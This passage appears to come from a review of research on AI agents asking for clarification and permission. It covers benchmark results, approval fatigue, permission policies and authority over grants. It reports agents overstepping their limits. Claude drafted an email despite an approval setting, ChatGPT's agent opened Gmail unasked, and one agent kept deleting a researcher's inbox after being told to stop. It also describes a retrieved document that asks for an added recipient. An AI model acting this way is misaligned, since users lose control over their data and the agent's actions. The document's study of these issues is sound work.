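| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
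| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points and unclear context by 51.3. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with the full request, and every run that finished broke a constraint.

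Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. Huang and colleagues instead took each run that contained a question and replaced its result with the average of three full-version runs of the same task, by the same model in the same harness:

*J*_clar = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

- *C* is 1 if the agent asked for information or permission and 0 if it didn't.
- *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed.
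- *F* is the share of the three matching full-version runs that succeeded.

The estimated gain is the average of *J*_clar − *J*. This estimate is generous in that it assumes the user supplies everything missing, assumes the agent then works as if it had known this from the start, and leaves out any violation that came before the question.

On this estimate, answers would raise completion by 15.4 points when the goal is unclear and by 8.0 points when the context is unclear. Compliance under unclear constraints would rise by only 4.5 points, to 30.1%, because the agents asked in fewer than one in 20 of those runs. Estimated success was 64.8% in the runs where they did ask. If they had asked every time, the same formula would give 76.5%, the same as with the full request.

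An agent tends to stop when the request leaves out a goal, and it is then fairly obvious what to ask the user. But a missing prohibition doesn't block any step of the task, so the agent finishes without asking.

The 4.7% compliance rate probably understates how often agents follow rules that a user simply forgot to mention, because in at least one task the designers did more than leave a rule out. In the full version of a meeting task, the request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and a tool's description warns that the packet exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints drops both warnings and invites the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge this encouragement. An agent that opened the packet did what the request allowed, but was marked as breaking a rule it couldn't see.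 The example is also a problem for the appeal to authority, since a user can explicitly permit something they would have refused if they had known what was in the packet.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness, as it did in UnderSpecBench. Across the six weakened versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints first, since agents are unlikely to ask about them, and then to describe the result they want. For instance, a user should say whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change. They didn't test whether this advice improves results.

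### Approving each action

A harness can stop the agent before each action until the user approves, so that confirmation doesn't depend on the agent choosing to ask. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally did this by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Flowhat (2026), a technology blog, the company's account put the approval rate at 93%. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97%. In auto mode, a model reviews the actions and the user sees far fewer prompts.

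A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and if 97 in 100 do, a careful user would approve 97. Tests with dangerous commands are better evidence of carelessness. According to the website Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the reviewing model blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

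Anthropic published these results to justify a new default in its own product, but the decline over a session is plausible, since people get tired of clicking. The tests concern whether commands are dangerous, not whether the task needs them. A reviewer looking for dangerous commands would have little reason to stop an agent from searching a mailbox for a date that was also in the calendar.

The same data show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through permission prompts by reflex. If so, it is better to show people a plan than a series of permissions. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may only want a small revision, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

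In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions. They also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. These agents tended either to interrupt users often or to let a model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

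Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without prompting the user, although it was set to require approval. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. This may be harmless for a draft, but Claude had treated the request as approval even though the user had chosen a setting that seemed to require a separate confirmation. The researchers couldn't inspect the products' code, and the products may have changed since.

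Users also need to be able to withdraw a permission after confirming it. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder from an existing session. Even when users can remove a permission, the agent may keep the access. *AC4A* (2026) turns a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July" into a formal permission, which the user can check and edit. If two permissions overlap, removing one may leave the agent with the same access through the other, and the user has to notice this.

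### Rules written in advance

Users could instead decide what to allow once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those goals and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

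The first group approved or refused every action. The second group decided on ten of the actions, after a model had allowed the other eight. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Write rules first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
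| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Surplus actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Surplus actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer surplus actions than people who reviewed each action individually, and 14.5 points fewer than people helped by a model. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most required actions.

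The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 surplus actions that the assistant carried out in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted. Even for private information, where "never" would have stopped both surplus actions and blocked nothing useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they didn't know what would come up that day.

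It isn't clear why the people who wrote rules approved so much. They saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask", so the comparison of approval rates leaves out those who had chosen "never". Even counting the actions that the rules settled automatically, 60.4% of surplus actions in this group went ahead, so this can't explain the whole gap. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

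The study covered one scripted day with no real money or messages at stake, and four broad categories may be too few. Yan also added later participants only to the group that wrote rules, although the gaps were slightly larger among the people assigned at random at the start.

The results depend on what counts as going too far. One of the surplus actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 rule writers who saw that prompt approved it, perhaps because they wanted the call. If the user's approval decides what the task includes, then none of the 133 approved actions exceeded the user's authority. Yan scores what the assigned task required separately from what each participant said they would like. A participant who approved $12 of travel insurance had the right to buy it, even though the trip didn't require it.

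More specific rules might help. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues built *Janus* (2026) to compare ways of involving users in permission decisions. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, the system first applies the user's standing rules, then passes any call those rules don't approve to an assistant, which can consult the user and can also turn a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, however, tests with simulated users showed that a rule that suited one case might not suit a later one.

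### Choosing a recipient or adding one

An agent doesn't have to ask about everything the user left out. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between resolving a choice within a grant and enlarging the grant. In their example, an assistant is allowed to send a report to a partner's authorised contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, so the assistant can fill in the name without asking. The assistant then retrieves a document that contains a request to copy Bob as well. Bob may have a good reason to see the report, but the grant doesn't cover him, and only someone with authority over the disclosure, not a document, can extend it.

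Whether the person answering has the authority to decide therefore matters more than how long the answer is. If an agent asks whether a draft is approved for external release, a single "yes" can send confidential data outside the company, so the answer must come from someone entitled to approve the release. Users can also allow some flexibility in advance, for example by letting an agent follow instructions from a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a safety monitor for phone agents that makes a similar separation, recording details the agent looked up for the user's task apart from instructions that appear on the screen.

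This distinction can eliminate many prompts. Zhou and Zhang see no need to ask again for each tool call when several calls carry out one decision the user has approved. The user can then focus on requests for more access and on ambiguities that affect whether an action is authorised.

In the product review example, suppose the employee has approved reading the calendar and posting in the team chat. If the calendar has two entries called "product review" and the organiser has cancelled one, the assistant can work out which date to announce. If the calendar has no date, searching the mailbox for it would require permission the employee has not given.

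With the contractors, it is harder to tell resolving a grant from enlarging it. If the employee approved a message to "the people who report to me", the assistant can look up the names in a staff directory. If the employee approved a message to "my team" and the directory lists the contractors as members, the assistant might be resolving a choice or adding two recipients, depending on whether the employee meant to leave the matter to the directory. The distinction requires a grant with fairly definite terms, which a vague request may not provide.

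The system can also turn a clear answer into a credential that allows more than the user approved. Suppose the user approves sending one summary to Alice, and the system grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service can check the credential correctly and still let the agent write to Bob. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is that the credentials allow only effects that the approved policy allows. Many ordinary permissions don't meet this condition. For example, an employee who approves posting a date in the chat will usually have given the assistant the right to post anything there.

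Sometimes no software enforces the limit. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

### Authorised but not necessary

The best argument for confirmation is that it can make a boundary legitimate when the task has no least set. A company with two competent managers can authorise either of them to sign a contract without showing that the other couldn't have done it. In the same way, the employee can choose one of the four minimal sets, the calendar and the chat. The assistant may then use those two but not the mailbox, even though the mailbox would have worked.

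The employee can't grant permissions that the company's rules forbid, and colleagues have an interest in who reads their chat messages. Within those limits, the employee's decision settles what the assistant may do, which is the information a system needs to issue credentials.

Confirming the request with the user largely settles what the assistant is authorised to do, but not which permissions the task needs. An employee who is tired of prompts may approve all four permissions, and the grant would be legitimate even though the assistant could do without two of them. An assistant that took only calendar and chat access without asking anyone would have a minimal set of permissions, but it wouldn't be authorised to use them.

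Approval also means less if the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Someone who lets an assistant "use email" to look up a date may not realise that this also lets it send email. Plain categories like Yan's make the consequences easier to see, but software then has to sort each tool into the right category. Yan built a classifier to do this and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

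The user may not have a settled answer to confirm. Wen and colleagues note that people who ask a research agent a question may not yet understand what they need, or may lack the technical knowledge to say it precisely. In 21% of the conversations where a researcher's final question added something to the original question, the original had lacked more than one kind of information, so a single clarifying question might not have been enough.

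When people haven't made up their minds, their answer can depend on what the agent proposes. Suppose the employee doesn't much care how the team hears about the review. The employee would say yes if the assistant proposed to look in the calendar and post in the chat, and would also say yes if it proposed to search the mailbox and send an email instead. The task and the employee's wishes are the same in both cases, but the two grants have no permission in common. If the employee saw both plans together, with a note of what each would let the assistant read, they could at least choose between them.
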